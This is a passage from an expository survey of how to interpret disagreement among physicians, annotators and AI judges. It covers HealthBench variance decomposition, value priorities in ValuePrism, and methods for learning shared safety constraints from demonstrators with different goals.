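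In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) added a term for each pair of judges that captures how much they vote together beyond what the true answer explains. With six AI judges, a weighted vote that assumed independence was 72% accurate at recognising toxic comments and 82% accurate at deciding whether a passage answered a question. Their method raised these figures to 79% and 90%. They also proved that if judges sometimes all err together, a method that assumes independence can keep getting a fixed share of answers wrong however many judges are added.

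The two kinds of extension can treat the same data in opposite ways. The four anaesthetists agree with each other more than the common answer predicts. If NUTMEG had data on where they trained, it would give them their own answer key, even if they had all learned from a faulty textbook. A model of correlated errors could discount their agreement as repetition, even if they were following a sound local custom. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and AI judges, assigns probabilities to both correctness and shared bias as explanations of agreement, and updates them as new judgments arrive. But more judgments from people with the same training may not distinguish a custom from a mistake. Showing the four anaesthetists the evidence behind the other hospital's practice would help, because people who had misread a textbook should change their answers, while people who weigh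 the risks differently might not.

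## Physicians judging chatbot answers and clinical dilemmas

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines physicians' judgments of chatbots' answers to health questions. It measures how much of the difference between judgments comes from the physicians and how much from what they judged. Dawid and Skene's method assumes that every case has one right answer, but this approach doesn't assume that anyone is right.

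HealthBench is a large dataset for testing medical AI. A physician reads a conversation and a chatbot's reply, then decides whether the reply meets a given criterion, such as one about emergencies or missing details. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these decisions, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case combines one conversation, one reply and one of 34 criteria.

The physicians considered the criterion met 77% of the time and disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Two physicians who each passed 77% of replies at random would disagree on about 35% of them (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The physicians therefore agreed more often than they would by chance, but they were far from applying a single standard.

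### Splitting the marks

Borgohain and Mariathas split the marks with this model, in which a mark is 1 if the physician considered the criterion met and 0 if not:

mark = overall mean + physician + criterion + residual

Statisticians call this a mixed model because it combines a fixed quantity, the overall mean, with effects that it treats as random draws. It assumes that physicians vary around the mean and estimates the variance of their effects, rather than estimating each physician's leniency separately. It does the same for the criteria. This keeps chance differences from being counted as leniency when a physician has marked only a few replies. Dividing each variance by the total gives the ICC.

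| Source | Variance | Share of total (ICC) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The square root of the physician variance is about 0.066, so a typical physician's pass rate was about 7 percentage points above or below average on comparable criteria. The corresponding figure for criteria is 17 points. Under this model, the physician ICC is also the correlation between two marks by the same physician on unrelated cases. It is only 0.024, so knowing that a physician failed one reply hardly helps predict whether that physician will fail the next.

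### What the residual contains

Borgohain and Mariathas equate the 2.4% with level noise and the 81.8% with pattern and occasion noise. The small physician share shows that the physicians were about equally lenient, but not that they agreed on which replies should pass. For example, two physicians marking the same 100 replies could each fail a different 23, one because the replies frighten the user unnecessarily and the other because they sound too reassuring. They would disagree about 46 replies, but their pass rates would be identical and the physician effect would be zero.

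HealthBench provides some evidence of such differences. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term that let each physician be stricter on some criteria than on others, it accounted for about half of the variance previously attributed to the criterion. That is roughly 8% of the total variance, more than three times the share for general leniency.

The 81.8% residual also includes differences that the physicians agree about, because the model has no term for the individual reply. If one reply tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance and another suggests resting, both physicians will probably pass the first and fail the second. The criterion and the physicians are the same for both replies, so the model can't attribute the difference to either and it ends up in the residual.

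The disagreement rate gives an estimate of this part's size. If a share p of physicians would pass a reply, the variance of their marks is p(1 − p), and two physicians picked at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The average variance within a case is therefore half the rate at which pairs disagree. Pairs disagreed 22% of the time, so this variance is about 0.11, or 61% of the total. The other 39% lies between cases. The criteria account for 15.8 points of it, which leaves about 23 points for differences between replies that the physicians saw in the same way. Just under 60 points of the residual remain for personal reactions and chance.

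The 39% is also an ICC, but it groups the marks by case, so it rises when physicians agree, whereas an ICC grouped by physician rises when some physicians are more lenient than others. Borgohain and Mariathas contrast their 2.4% with an ICC of 0.43 among clinicians on another medical benchmark, but the 0.43 measures agreement, so its closest counterpart in HealthBench is about 0.39.

### Why the rest cannot be divided

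Generalizability theory covers how to design a study that can separate such sources of variation. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, introduce it through medical students' exams. Classical test theory treats a mark as a true score plus a single error, while generalizability theory divides the error among its sources, called facets. In a practical exam, these could be the examiner, the actor who plays the patient and the medical case.

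In a crossed design, everyone meets every condition, as when Ruth, Omar and Lena all marked the same three drives. In a nested design, each student gets a different set of questions, so it can be hard to tell whether a low mark comes from hard questions or a weak student. Researchers use a first study to estimate how much variance comes from each facet, such as examiners or cases, and then calculate how many of each an exam needs to give dependable marks.

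The same calculation works for HealthBench. If n different physicians mark each case and the developer averages their marks, the share of variance in the averages that comes from real differences between cases is:

dependability = 0.39/(0.39 + 0.61/n)

This gives 0.39 for one physician, 0.56 for two and 0.76 for five. With more physicians, the average gets closer to what physicians as a whole would say, including any mistake or custom that most of them share.

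Finding physicians' individual styles requires knowing why their judgments differ, while averaging those judgments does not. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had exactly two physicians, and no physician marked the same case twice, so the data lack repeat marks, as did the driving examiners' single round. Having every physician mark every case once would not solve this problem. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) analysed 14,400 automated essay scores covering every combination of 300 people, two tasks, six text encoders and four scoring methods. Each combination had only one score, so the analysis had to treat the most specific interaction as error.

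When a supervisor rates the same trainee several times, researchers can separate the supervisor's view of that trainee from variation between encounters. In *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency*, a study of trainee ear, nose and throat surgeons, supervisors' general severity accounted for 10.8% of the variance in ratings, their views of particular trainees for 10.4%, and variation from one encounter to the next for 40.1%.

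Doctors who have judged the same cases twice have often changed their minds. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, describe a study by Rutkow and colleagues that asked surgeons about the same situations twice. In 12 of 19 test cases, at least a fifth of the answers reversed. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists re-read the same biopsies at least six months later. They repeated their diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer but only 53% of the time for atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells. From the atypia figure, Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise might make up 20% to 40% of their residual, though they have no repeated marks to check this.

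Other disagreements persist after annotators review their labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses data from four annotators who decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and who explained each label. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed everyone's labels and explanations without seeing who had written them. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items, but the odds that annotators rejected their own earlier label were about a third lower. The annotators seem to have read the ambiguous sentences differently and stood by their readings.

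Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves, which probably inflates the ninefold figure. Four people is also a small sample, and rereading one's own explanation may be more persuasive than starting over.

### Borderline replies and missing information

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for features that predict when physicians will disagree, but most explained very little. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variance in the marks but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on the measure. Removing the marks of seven unusual physicians reduced the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably, and a model that used the meaning of the text did no better than guessing.

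Disagreement did peak at borderline replies. It was 38.5% for replies with a pass rate below one half and 1.9% for those above 94%. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because Borgohain and Mariathas calculated the pass rates from the same marks that defined disagreement, and a reply that almost everyone passes can have little disagreement. When they left out the mark in question, reply quality still predicted disagreement but explained only 3% of it.

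The more surprising result came from 8,526 cases in which other physicians had agreed on whether the user's question involved uncertainty, and what kind. Some uncertainty was reducible, because the user had left out details or asked an ambiguous question, and some arose because the medicine was unsettled.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
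| Only unsettled medicine | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing or ambiguous information multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while unsettled medicine had no detectable effect. One possible reason is that physicians fill the gaps differently. If a user asks about a painkiller without giving an age or medical history, one physician may picture a healthy adult and another an elderly patient with kidney disease. They may then give different marks even if they share every standard. Where physicians know the medicine is unsettled, they may share the norm that a good reply should express that uncertainty, even if they would choose different treatments.

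Questions with missing details may also differ in other ways, such as which criteria apply to them, because nobody assigned the missing details at random. Adding the details to half of the questions and having physicians mark replies to both versions would be a better test. The uncertainty categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of that variation would probably remain even if every user gave a full history.

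### Dilemmas with two reasonable answers

Under HealthBench's criteria, a reply either meets the standard or does not. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) starts with decisions on which reasonable physicians can differ. Its instrument, ValuePrism, consists of 50 written cases with two options each. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding in the brain and may survive with serious disabilities. The parents want treatment to continue, but several clinicians consider it disproportionate. Hospital policy and state law permit either continued intensive care or comfort care.

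The language model GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from examples in the medical literature. Physicians reviewed 110 of them and rejected 60. They often rejected a case because clinical evidence settled it, or because the patient's capacity to decide or a relative's authority to do so resolved the dilemma. The reviewers thus used their judgment to remove many of the cases that a shared norm would settle, before anyone collected the choices used in the analysis.

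Each option carries a label for four values that medical ethics does not rank. These are autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly). An option scores 1 if it promotes a value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. The people and models making the choices do not see these labels. Chandak and colleagues then fit this equation for each decision-maker:

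log-odds of choosing option 1 = sum over the four values of (weight × difference in score between option 1 and option 2)

Suppose option 1 respects a patient's refusal of treatment but exposes the patient to harm, while option 2 does the reverse. The difference is 2 for autonomy, −2 for nonmaleficence and 0 for the other two values. A physician with weights of 0.6 for autonomy and 0.3 for nonmaleficence has log-odds of 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, which is a 65% chance of choosing option 1. In practice, the weights are estimated by finding those that best fit the choices on all 50 cases.

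The last step turns the weights into percentages that add up to 100:

priority of a value = exp(weight/T) / sum of exp(weight/T) over all four values

Chandak and colleagues set T to 0.262 because that setting best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. If the physician in the example gives beneficence and justice weights of zero, the priorities are about 66% for autonomy, 21% for nonmaleficence, and 7% each for beneficence and justice. A value with no influence on the choices therefore still gets a percentage, so the percentages are best read as a comparison between values.

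Judgement analysis, an older medical method, also infers what matters to a doctor from decisions on written cases. *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* used it with Irish general practitioners, running a separate regression for each doctor to estimate how much weight they gave to different facts about patients with back pain. ValuePrism uses ethical values instead of these facts, and the values are harder to label.

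### Divided physicians and consistent models

Twenty-five physicians in the United States decided all 50 cases. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.244, and in 24 cases no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. In a case with the median amount of disagreement, they split 18 to 7. Some pairs of physicians chose the same option in 82% of cases and others in only 38%.

Their pooled choices gave autonomy a priority of 43.7%, beneficence 28.6%, nonmaleficence 14.8% and justice 12.9%. Individual physicians' priority for autonomy ranged from 17% to 81%. These differences could be stable personal styles of the kind hidden in HealthBench's residual. The method looks for a pattern across many cases, so it doesn't need repeated answers to the same case. But 50 choices are few for estimating four weights, and for 14 of the 25 physicians, a statistical test could not distinguish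 the result from equal weighting.

In January 2026, Chandak and colleagues gave the same cases to 12 language models ten times each. Eleven of the models gave the same answer all ten times in more than half the cases. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of cases. The models usually discussed values on both sides before reaching the same recommendation again. Rewording the cases changed few answers, and the models were just as consistent when they weren't told to choose one option.

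The models were about as consistent on cases that divided the physicians as on cases where the physicians agreed. Chandak and colleagues correlated the variability of each model's answers with the physicians' disagreement across cases. The correlations averaged −0.005 and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. A patient who asks one model about the newborn case several times is therefore unlikely to learn that physicians disagree about it.

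This compares differences between physicians with variation within a single model. Each physician answered only once, and might also be very consistent if asked ten times. It is better to compare differences between physicians with differences between models. Pairs of models made the same choice in 60% to 92% of cases, so they agreed more than the physicians did but still differed.

A hospital's choice of model could therefore matter. GPT-5.2 gave autonomy a priority of only 6%, and its profile was further from the physicians' pooled profile than 95% of individual physicians' profiles were. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Chandak and colleagues tested in July, gave autonomy 12%, and its profile fell just inside the physicians' range. Cutler and colleagues linked regional differences in spending to doctors' beliefs. If doctors everywhere relied on one model, those differences might shrink without care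 improving.

### How far the value weights can be trusted

Chandak and colleagues recruited the physicians, who were unpaid volunteers, mainly through academic medical centres. A different group might have put less weight on autonomy. The results also depend on the statistical method. Estimating all the physicians and models together, from the same choices, raised the physicians' priority for autonomy from 43.7% to 55.8% and lowered justice from 12.9% to 5.0%.

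Physicians must also choose from the options each case gives. A physician treating the newborn might ask for another scan, consult a colleague or talk with the parents again, and skill at finding such alternatives may be part of a physician's style. ValuePrism excludes these alternatives so that everyone's choices are comparable.

The value labels are the weakest part of the method, because physicians disagree about them too. When eight physicians labelled the options again, pairs of them agreed on 59% of the labels. Most disagreements were over whether an option affected a value at all. When Chandak and colleagues recalculated the priorities with the new labels, the top value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, and the full ranking stayed the same for only two. The order of the models by their distance from the physicians changed less.

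Even this test was fairly lenient. The eight physicians had helped to write or approve the original cases, and Chandak and colleagues kept the original label whenever the physicians reached no majority, which happened for 35.5% of labels.

### Two readings of the same split

A split between two physicians means different things in the two studies. Borgohain and Mariathas look for a common standard and for obstacles to applying it, such as missing information. If a developer reduces the marks in HealthBench to one correct answer per case, an AI system whose answer matches the minority view is counted as wrong. Chandak and colleagues start from cases in which several answers are reasonable, so they treat a split as evidence of what each physician values. *Measuring clinical uncertainty and equipoise by applying the agreement study methodology* recommends using such splits to measure how uncertain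 a treatment decision is, by asking clinicians from many backgrounds about the same patients. It rejects the idea that a poll could identify the right treatment.

Analysts choose how to read disagreement before the analysis, and either reading could be wrong for a particular case. Two physicians may disagree about a HealthBench reply because one cares more about frightening the user and the other about missing an emergency, and adding detail would not resolve that disagreement. In ValuePrism, two physicians who value the same things may still choose differently for the newborn because one expects a much worse disability. The equation would record that difference in prognosis as a difference in values, a problem that also affects the estimates of Danish doctors' preferences. Asking each physician how likely the baby is to survive without severe disability would help separate prognosis from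 values.

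## Drivers and grid worlds: finding rules that demonstrators with different goals all obey

Researchers can ask physicians both what they would do and how likely they think a baby is to survive, but a system that learns by watching traffic observes only what drivers do. Suppose a driver on the way to work avoids a street that would have saved three minutes. The street may be closed to cars, or the driver may dislike its speed bumps, and the detour looks the same either way. Watching the driver make the same trip for a year would not show which explanation is right.

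Drivers with other destinations can help show whether there is a rule against using the street. Suppose that without a rule, 80% of the drivers for whom the street is a short cut would use it. The probability that three such drivers all avoid it is 0.2³, or 0.8%, without a rule and close to 100% with one, so their detours favour a rule by about 125 to 1. Drivers with little reason to use the street provide much weaker evidence. If each had only a 1% chance of using it without a rule, the absence of 100 of them would favour a rule by less than 3 to 1. These calculations assume that the drivers' tastes are independent, so they fail if all the drivers avoid the street because they dislike speed bumps.

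### Goals, costs and limits

Researchers usually describe this problem as a constrained decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a reward for every step. A policy specifies how likely a person is to take each action in each state. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a limit:

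choose the policy with the highest expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ limit, for every cost

In traffic, each driver has a different reward, but all drivers share the same constraints, each made up of a cost and a limit. For example, a ban on entering a closed street is a hard constraint with a cost of 1 per entry and a limit of zero. A higher limit permits some entries on average.

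In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) try to find a constraint that holds across several tasks. They assume that the learner knows each demonstrator's goal and that demonstrators take the permitted route that best serves their goal, or nearly so. Any better route must then break an unknown rule, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. In one example, demonstrators take the shortest permitted path between two points on a 5 × 5 grid. Each square may be allowed or forbidden, so there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible rules before the learner sees any demonstrations.

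| Paths observed | Possible rules left, using only the paths taken | Possible rules left, also using shorter paths not taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The four paths leave eight squares unvisited, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. The shorter paths that nobody took eliminate all but three. Further demonstrations could not narrow these down, because on any trip, every shorter route through one of the two doubtful squares also passes through the other.

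### A game across tasks

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat the problem as a game between two programs, which also works when there are too many states to list. One program searches for policies and the other for a constraint. The learner still has to know the reward for each task. The game goes as follows:

1. The constraint program proposes a constraint that the demonstrators satisfy in every task.
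2. For each task, the policy program finds the policy that earns the most reward under that constraint.
3. The constraint program looks for the constraint that maximises this sum, counting all the policies found so far:

   sum over tasks of (cost of the learned policy − cost of the demonstrator's policy)

4. The programs repeat steps 2 and 3, and the learner keeps the constraint that works best on separate data.

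Step 3 raises the penalty on high-reward behaviour that the demonstrators avoided. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), which adopts the method, describes this step as training a classifier to distinguish the states a learned policy visits from those the demonstrator visits.

With a single task, the classifier can succeed by forbidding everything the demonstrator did not do. A robot that has only watched someone make toast might conclude that opening the fridge is as bad as breaking a plate. If it also watches someone cook dinner, it sees them open the fridge without breaking any plates.

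Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. The demonstrators were other simulated robots that had been trained with the true walls and crossed the maze in ten different tasks. A constraint learned from one task contained imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed, presumably because each had already forbidden too much. A single constraint trained on all ten tasks together nearly reproduced the real maze.

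The method does not guarantee finding the true constraint. Kim and colleagues prove that the constraint is identifiable if there are as many distinct demonstrators as combinations of state and action, which would be 180 on a 6 × 6 grid with five actions. The constraint must also prevent each demonstrator from earning a higher reward, and no demonstrator's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. They consider these conditions too demanding in practice, and aim instead for a constraint that works well on average for new tasks of the same kind. Halving the error they tolerate requires about four times as many tasks. This weaker guarantee does not extend to other kinds of task, so a system that learned from commuters might not behave well as an ambulance driver.

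### Treating any mixture of safe behaviour as safe

An observer rarely knows exactly what each driver wants. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, avoid the need to know by looking only at what the demonstrators did. They describe each demonstrator by a few features, such as average speed, and assume that every cost is a weighted sum of these features. If demonstrators A and B both stay within a limit, then any mixture of them does too:

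cost of the mixture = λ × cost of A + (1 − λ) × cost of B ≤ limit

Here λ is the share of trips on which the system behaves like A. The inequality holds because an average of two numbers cannot be larger than both. The argument works even if the learner is not given the weights or the limit, and it extends to any number of demonstrators and constraints.

Suppose the features are the average number of seconds per trip that a driver spends too close to the car in front and the number spent above 100 km/h. Driver A scores 2 and 10, B scores 8 and 2, and C scores 1 and 1. These points form a triangle on a graph, and the method treats every policy inside it as safe. Suppose the hidden rule is that the two numbers may add up to at most 12. The totals for A, B and C are 12, 10 and 2, so all three obey it. A policy that drives like A on half its trips and like B on the other half scores 5 and 6,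 which adds up to 11, so it obeys the rule too. A driver who scores 8 and 10 would break the rule, and that point lies outside the triangle.

A driver who scores 0 and 0 is also outside the set, although this rule permits such driving. The learner cannot infer that lower scores are better, because there might also be a minimum speed. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the set, some combination of goals and constraints fits all the demonstrations but makes the policy unsafe, so the set is as large as it can be without further assumptions.

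The features have to capture what makes behaviour dangerous. If one driver passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, a safe mixture goes left on some trips and right on others. But if the only feature were the car's average position across the road, driving straight into the obstacle would score the same as that mixture.

Lindner and colleagues show that inferring a reward that includes a penalty for breaking the rule can fail when the rule limits an average. Suppose drivers may use a bus lane on at most half their trips, and the lane saves one driver a minute each time. This driver would always use the lane if the penalty were equivalent to less than a minute, and never use it if the penalty were larger. A penalty equivalent to exactly a minute would make using it half the time acceptable, but a driver who saves five minutes would then use the lane on every trip, so no single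 penalty explains both drivers. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by weighting the learned constraint differently for each task.

Lindner and colleagues tested their method in a driving simulator, with cars turning left, turning right or going straight at a four-way junction. The goals and driving preferences varied, but all the demonstrators obeyed the same constraints. The learned policies were safe, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned high rewards. When the demonstrations included only turns, the system could still go straight safely. It also remained safe after the researchers replaced defensive drivers in the surrounding traffic with aggressive ones. Sometimes the search for a safe policy failed, and the car stood still before the junction.

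Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, which also lowered the reward, but ignored speed limits and safe distances when they conflicted with the reward. An idealised form of imitation did better than the new method on familiar tasks. It did much worse when it had to go straight, and became unsafe among aggressive drivers.

Kim and colleagues object that a system limited to mixtures of past behaviour may perform very badly on a new task. The successful trips straight across the junction show that the restriction is not always severe, but the mixtures are not guaranteed to include a good solution. The method also does not identify which behaviours are absent because of a rule. If no demonstrator drove slowly, slow driving would be outside the safe set whether the law forbade it or everyone was in a hurry.

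### Grouping people by taste

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to separate rules from tastes directly. In it, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) assume a fixed number of types of person, each with different tastes, and a set C of places that nobody may enter. The learner knows neither the tastes nor which type produced each path. If a path avoids C, its probability is:

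P(path) = sum over types k of [share of type k × exp(reward of the path for type k) / Z(C, k)]

If the path enters C, its probability is zero. Z(C, k) is the sum of exp(reward) over all paths that avoid C, so that the probabilities for each type add up to 1.

Suppose people of one type can choose among three paths for which exp(reward) is 6, 3 and 1. Z is then 10, and the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. If nobody is seen on the most attractive path, putting one of its tiles in C reduces Z to 4 and makes every observed path 2.5 times as probable. If nobody is seen on the least attractive path, forbidding it makes the others only about 1.1 times as probable. The formula therefore gives more weight to people's absence from a place when that place is tempting.

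The algorithm uses the same alternation as Dawid and Skene's method for the anaesthetists, with an extra step for the constraints:

1. Start with random tastes for each type and an empty set C.
2. Estimate the probability that each path came from each type.
3. Update the size of each type, and adjust its tastes so that the model's paths cross about as much of each terrain as the observed ones.
4. Consider every tile that no path visited, and add to C the one that most increases the probability of the data. Continue until the next tile would add too little.
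5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the fit stops improving.

Shah and colleagues tried it on a 6 × 6 grid with grass, rocks, water and plain ground. Ten simulated paths came from walkers who preferred grass and ten from walkers who preferred rocks, all heading for the same corner. The algorithm received the 20 paths in random order without labels. It recovered both preferences and marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless tiles that no walker had visited, including a plain-ground tile near the top right.

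The stopping threshold helps explain such mistakes. Suppose the algorithm forbids a tile whenever doing so raises the average log-probability of a path by more than 0.05, one of the thresholds that Shah and colleagues tested. If 6% of walkers would normally cross a tile but no demonstrator does, forbidding it raises that average by −log(0.94), or 0.062, so the algorithm forbids it. Twenty independent walkers would all miss such a tile 29% of the time. A higher threshold produced fewer false constraints, but it can also make the algorithm miss real ones.

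The water test is also easier than it looks. Both types of simulated walker dislike water, so they would have tended to avoid it even if they had been allowed to enter it. A harder test would have put the forbidden tiles on terrain that the walkers like.

On a 5 × 5 grid, the method's mean squared error in identifying constraints was 0.027. An earlier maximum-likelihood method scored 0.25, and *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which uses a neural network, scored 0.36. On 25 tiles, an error of 0.25 is equivalent to misclassifying about six tiles, and 0.027 to less than one. The improvement does not seem to come mainly from separating the two tastes, though. When Shah and colleagues repeated their own method with a single type, it did almost as well:

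| Average of 50 runs | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| Marked tiles that were really forbidden | 86% | 87% |
| Forbidden tiles that the method found | 94% | 96% |

The search ignores every tile that anyone visited, so its accuracy probably depends mostly on having walkers with different tastes, whether or not the algorithm sorts them into types. A user must also choose the number of types in advance, which is difficult with real data.

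A similar result holds when people compare pairs of paths instead of demonstrating them. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) prove that a single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks every safe path above every unsafe one, if there is enough data and people's shared aversion to danger is strong enough. But the model also learns the goals of whoever contributes the most comparisons. In one simulated task, users who wanted to stand still supplied ten times as much data as those who wanted to run, and the model overvalued standing still. Lin and Brown therefore learn a range of safe skills from the comparisons and combine them for new tasks, rather than reusing the pooled reward.

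The proof requires the shared penalty to outweigh anything a person could gain on a path, so breaking the rule is never worthwhile. With ten steps and a personal reward between −1 and 1 at each, the penalty would have to be more than 20.

### When people break the rule

In Shah and colleagues' formula, a path that enters a forbidden tile has probability zero. If one walker in 20 crosses a water tile, the algorithm can no longer treat that tile as forbidden. Real drivers also break rules, and one driver who runs a red light could keep the algorithm from learning that drivers must stop at red lights. More data makes this worse. If 1% of paths break a rule, the chance of seeing at least one violation is 18% with 20 paths and over 99% with 500.

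Lindner and colleagues also name as a main limitation that their method assumes the demonstrations are safe. If the data include a reckless driver, the method expands the safe set to include that driver's behaviour and every mixture of it with the other demonstrated behaviours.

In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) measured how violations affect methods that learn constraints by degrees. They gave several algorithms demonstrations from simulated robots in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the paths broke the true constraint. The learned policies violated the constraint more often as this share rose. The most robust algorithm, based on the same maximum-entropy model of behaviour that Shah and colleagues use, got sharply worse only at 80%.

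One alternative is to look for a limit that holds on average. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of using no more than 3 units of energy per trip. A hard constraint would apply this limit to every trip, while a soft constraint allows a trip that uses 5 units if others use less. On four simulated tasks, the method's mean squared error ranged from 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.31 for two earlier methods. The method assumes the learner knows the reward, and the researchers left demonstrations from several experts for future work.

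A limit on an average suits an energy budget better than it suits most norms. If drivers run one red light in 500, a soft constraint can fit their behaviour by allowing one in 500, but the drivers would probably say each violation was wrong. The learner needs to keep the rule strict while accounting for people's occasional failures to follow it.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, do this by separating the content of a norm from how often people comply. A norm classifies behaviour as compliant or not, and the learner expects most people to comply most of the time while pursuing their own interests. It updates its belief in each possible norm with Bayes' rule:

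P(norm | actions) ∝ P(actions | norm) × P(norm)

Suppose people who come across a neighbour's apples take them 60% of the time if there is no norm against it, and 5% if there is. After nine people leave the apples and one takes them, the evidence favours a norm by (0.95/0.40)⁹ × (0.05/0.60), or about 200 to 1. The one theft divides the odds of a norm by 12 but does not rule it out.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the idea in a simulated world where agents eat apples that grow back more slowly as a river gets dirty. A newcomer watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms. The experienced agents followed five of them, including a ban on taking apples from another agent's territory and a requirement that cleaners clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty. By the end, the newcomer had on average accepted 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms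 it accepted were real.

Some of the false norms arose because a situation never came up. For example, the newcomer often concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. Other false norms overlapped with a real one, such as a rule about 40% dirt alongside one about 30%, and the method judged each norm separately.

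The newcomer also missed a real duty. Farmers had to pay the cleaners in apples, but often could not catch up with them to do so. After 300 steps, the newcomer gave this norm a probability of only 40% on average. Allowing for violations therefore does not fully solve the problem, because the learner also has to distinguish people who ignore a duty from people who try and fail to perform it.

In another experiment, three agents began with no established norms. Each took the others' behaviour as possible evidence of norms and tried out the ones it found plausible. They converged on shared norms, many of which served no purpose. This resembles pluralistic ignorance, in that a norm can persist because everyone infers it from everyone else.

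### People and simulated demonstrators

The experiments on all three main methods used only simulated demonstrators, whose true constraints the researchers had chosen. A few related studies observed people:

| Study | Demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Simulated robots |
| Lindner and colleagues | Simulated grid walkers and drivers |
| Shah and colleagues | Simulated grid walkers |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | Simulated agents |
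| Liu and colleagues | Simulated robots, and simulated drivers among recorded human traffic |
| Chou and colleagues | Computed paths, and human steering in a driving simulator |
| Gaurav and colleagues | Simulated agents, and recorded human drivers on motorways |

Human behaviour was harder to interpret. In Chou and colleagues' driving simulator, people steered round a box and between trees without always taking the shortest route, and the error was higher than in any of their other experiments. On the motorway recordings, Gaurav and colleagues' learned constraint permitted drivers' actual speeds and distances more often than constraints from earlier methods did. This does not show that the constraint forbids only what drivers consider wrong.

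Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had a cleaner comparison. They first observed people walking to a goal across an empty floor to estimate which routes people prefer. They then applied their method to 16 volunteers who made the same walk with an obstacle in the way. The method correctly found an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three squares that were not part of it. Because they had seen how people walk without the obstacle, they could attribute the detour to it with more confidence. The same comparison is rarely possible with a social rule such as a speed limit, because researchers can't suspend the rule to see how people would drive without it.

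### Rules that only this group shares

Even with a perfect inference method, a researcher who sampled only British drivers would conclude that everyone must keep left. A custom shared by the whole sample looks the same in the data as a universal rule, and adding more drivers from Britain would only strengthen the mistake. The sample needs drivers who differ in community as well as in goals, because a courier and a commuter from the same town probably share local customs.

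Once the sample includes several communities, the learner has to decide which constraints apply to whom. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method by Qiao and colleagues that sorts demonstrators into groups and infers a separate constraint for each group. Shah and colleagues instead sort demonstrators by taste and assume that everyone has the same constraints. If half the walkers in a park never step on the grass, the first method could infer a rule that applies only to that half, while the second could infer that they dislike grass. Records of where the walkers come from might help distinguish these explanations, but people from one town can also share a taste.

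A constraint can apply to everyone without being a norm, like the water that the simulated walkers cannot enter. Criticism would help distinguish norms from other constraints, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest adding punishment and approval to their model as evidence that a norm exists. But a system that learns only from faultless demonstrations would see very little criticism.

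## Table tennis and lane choice: splitting rewards into a shared part and a personal part

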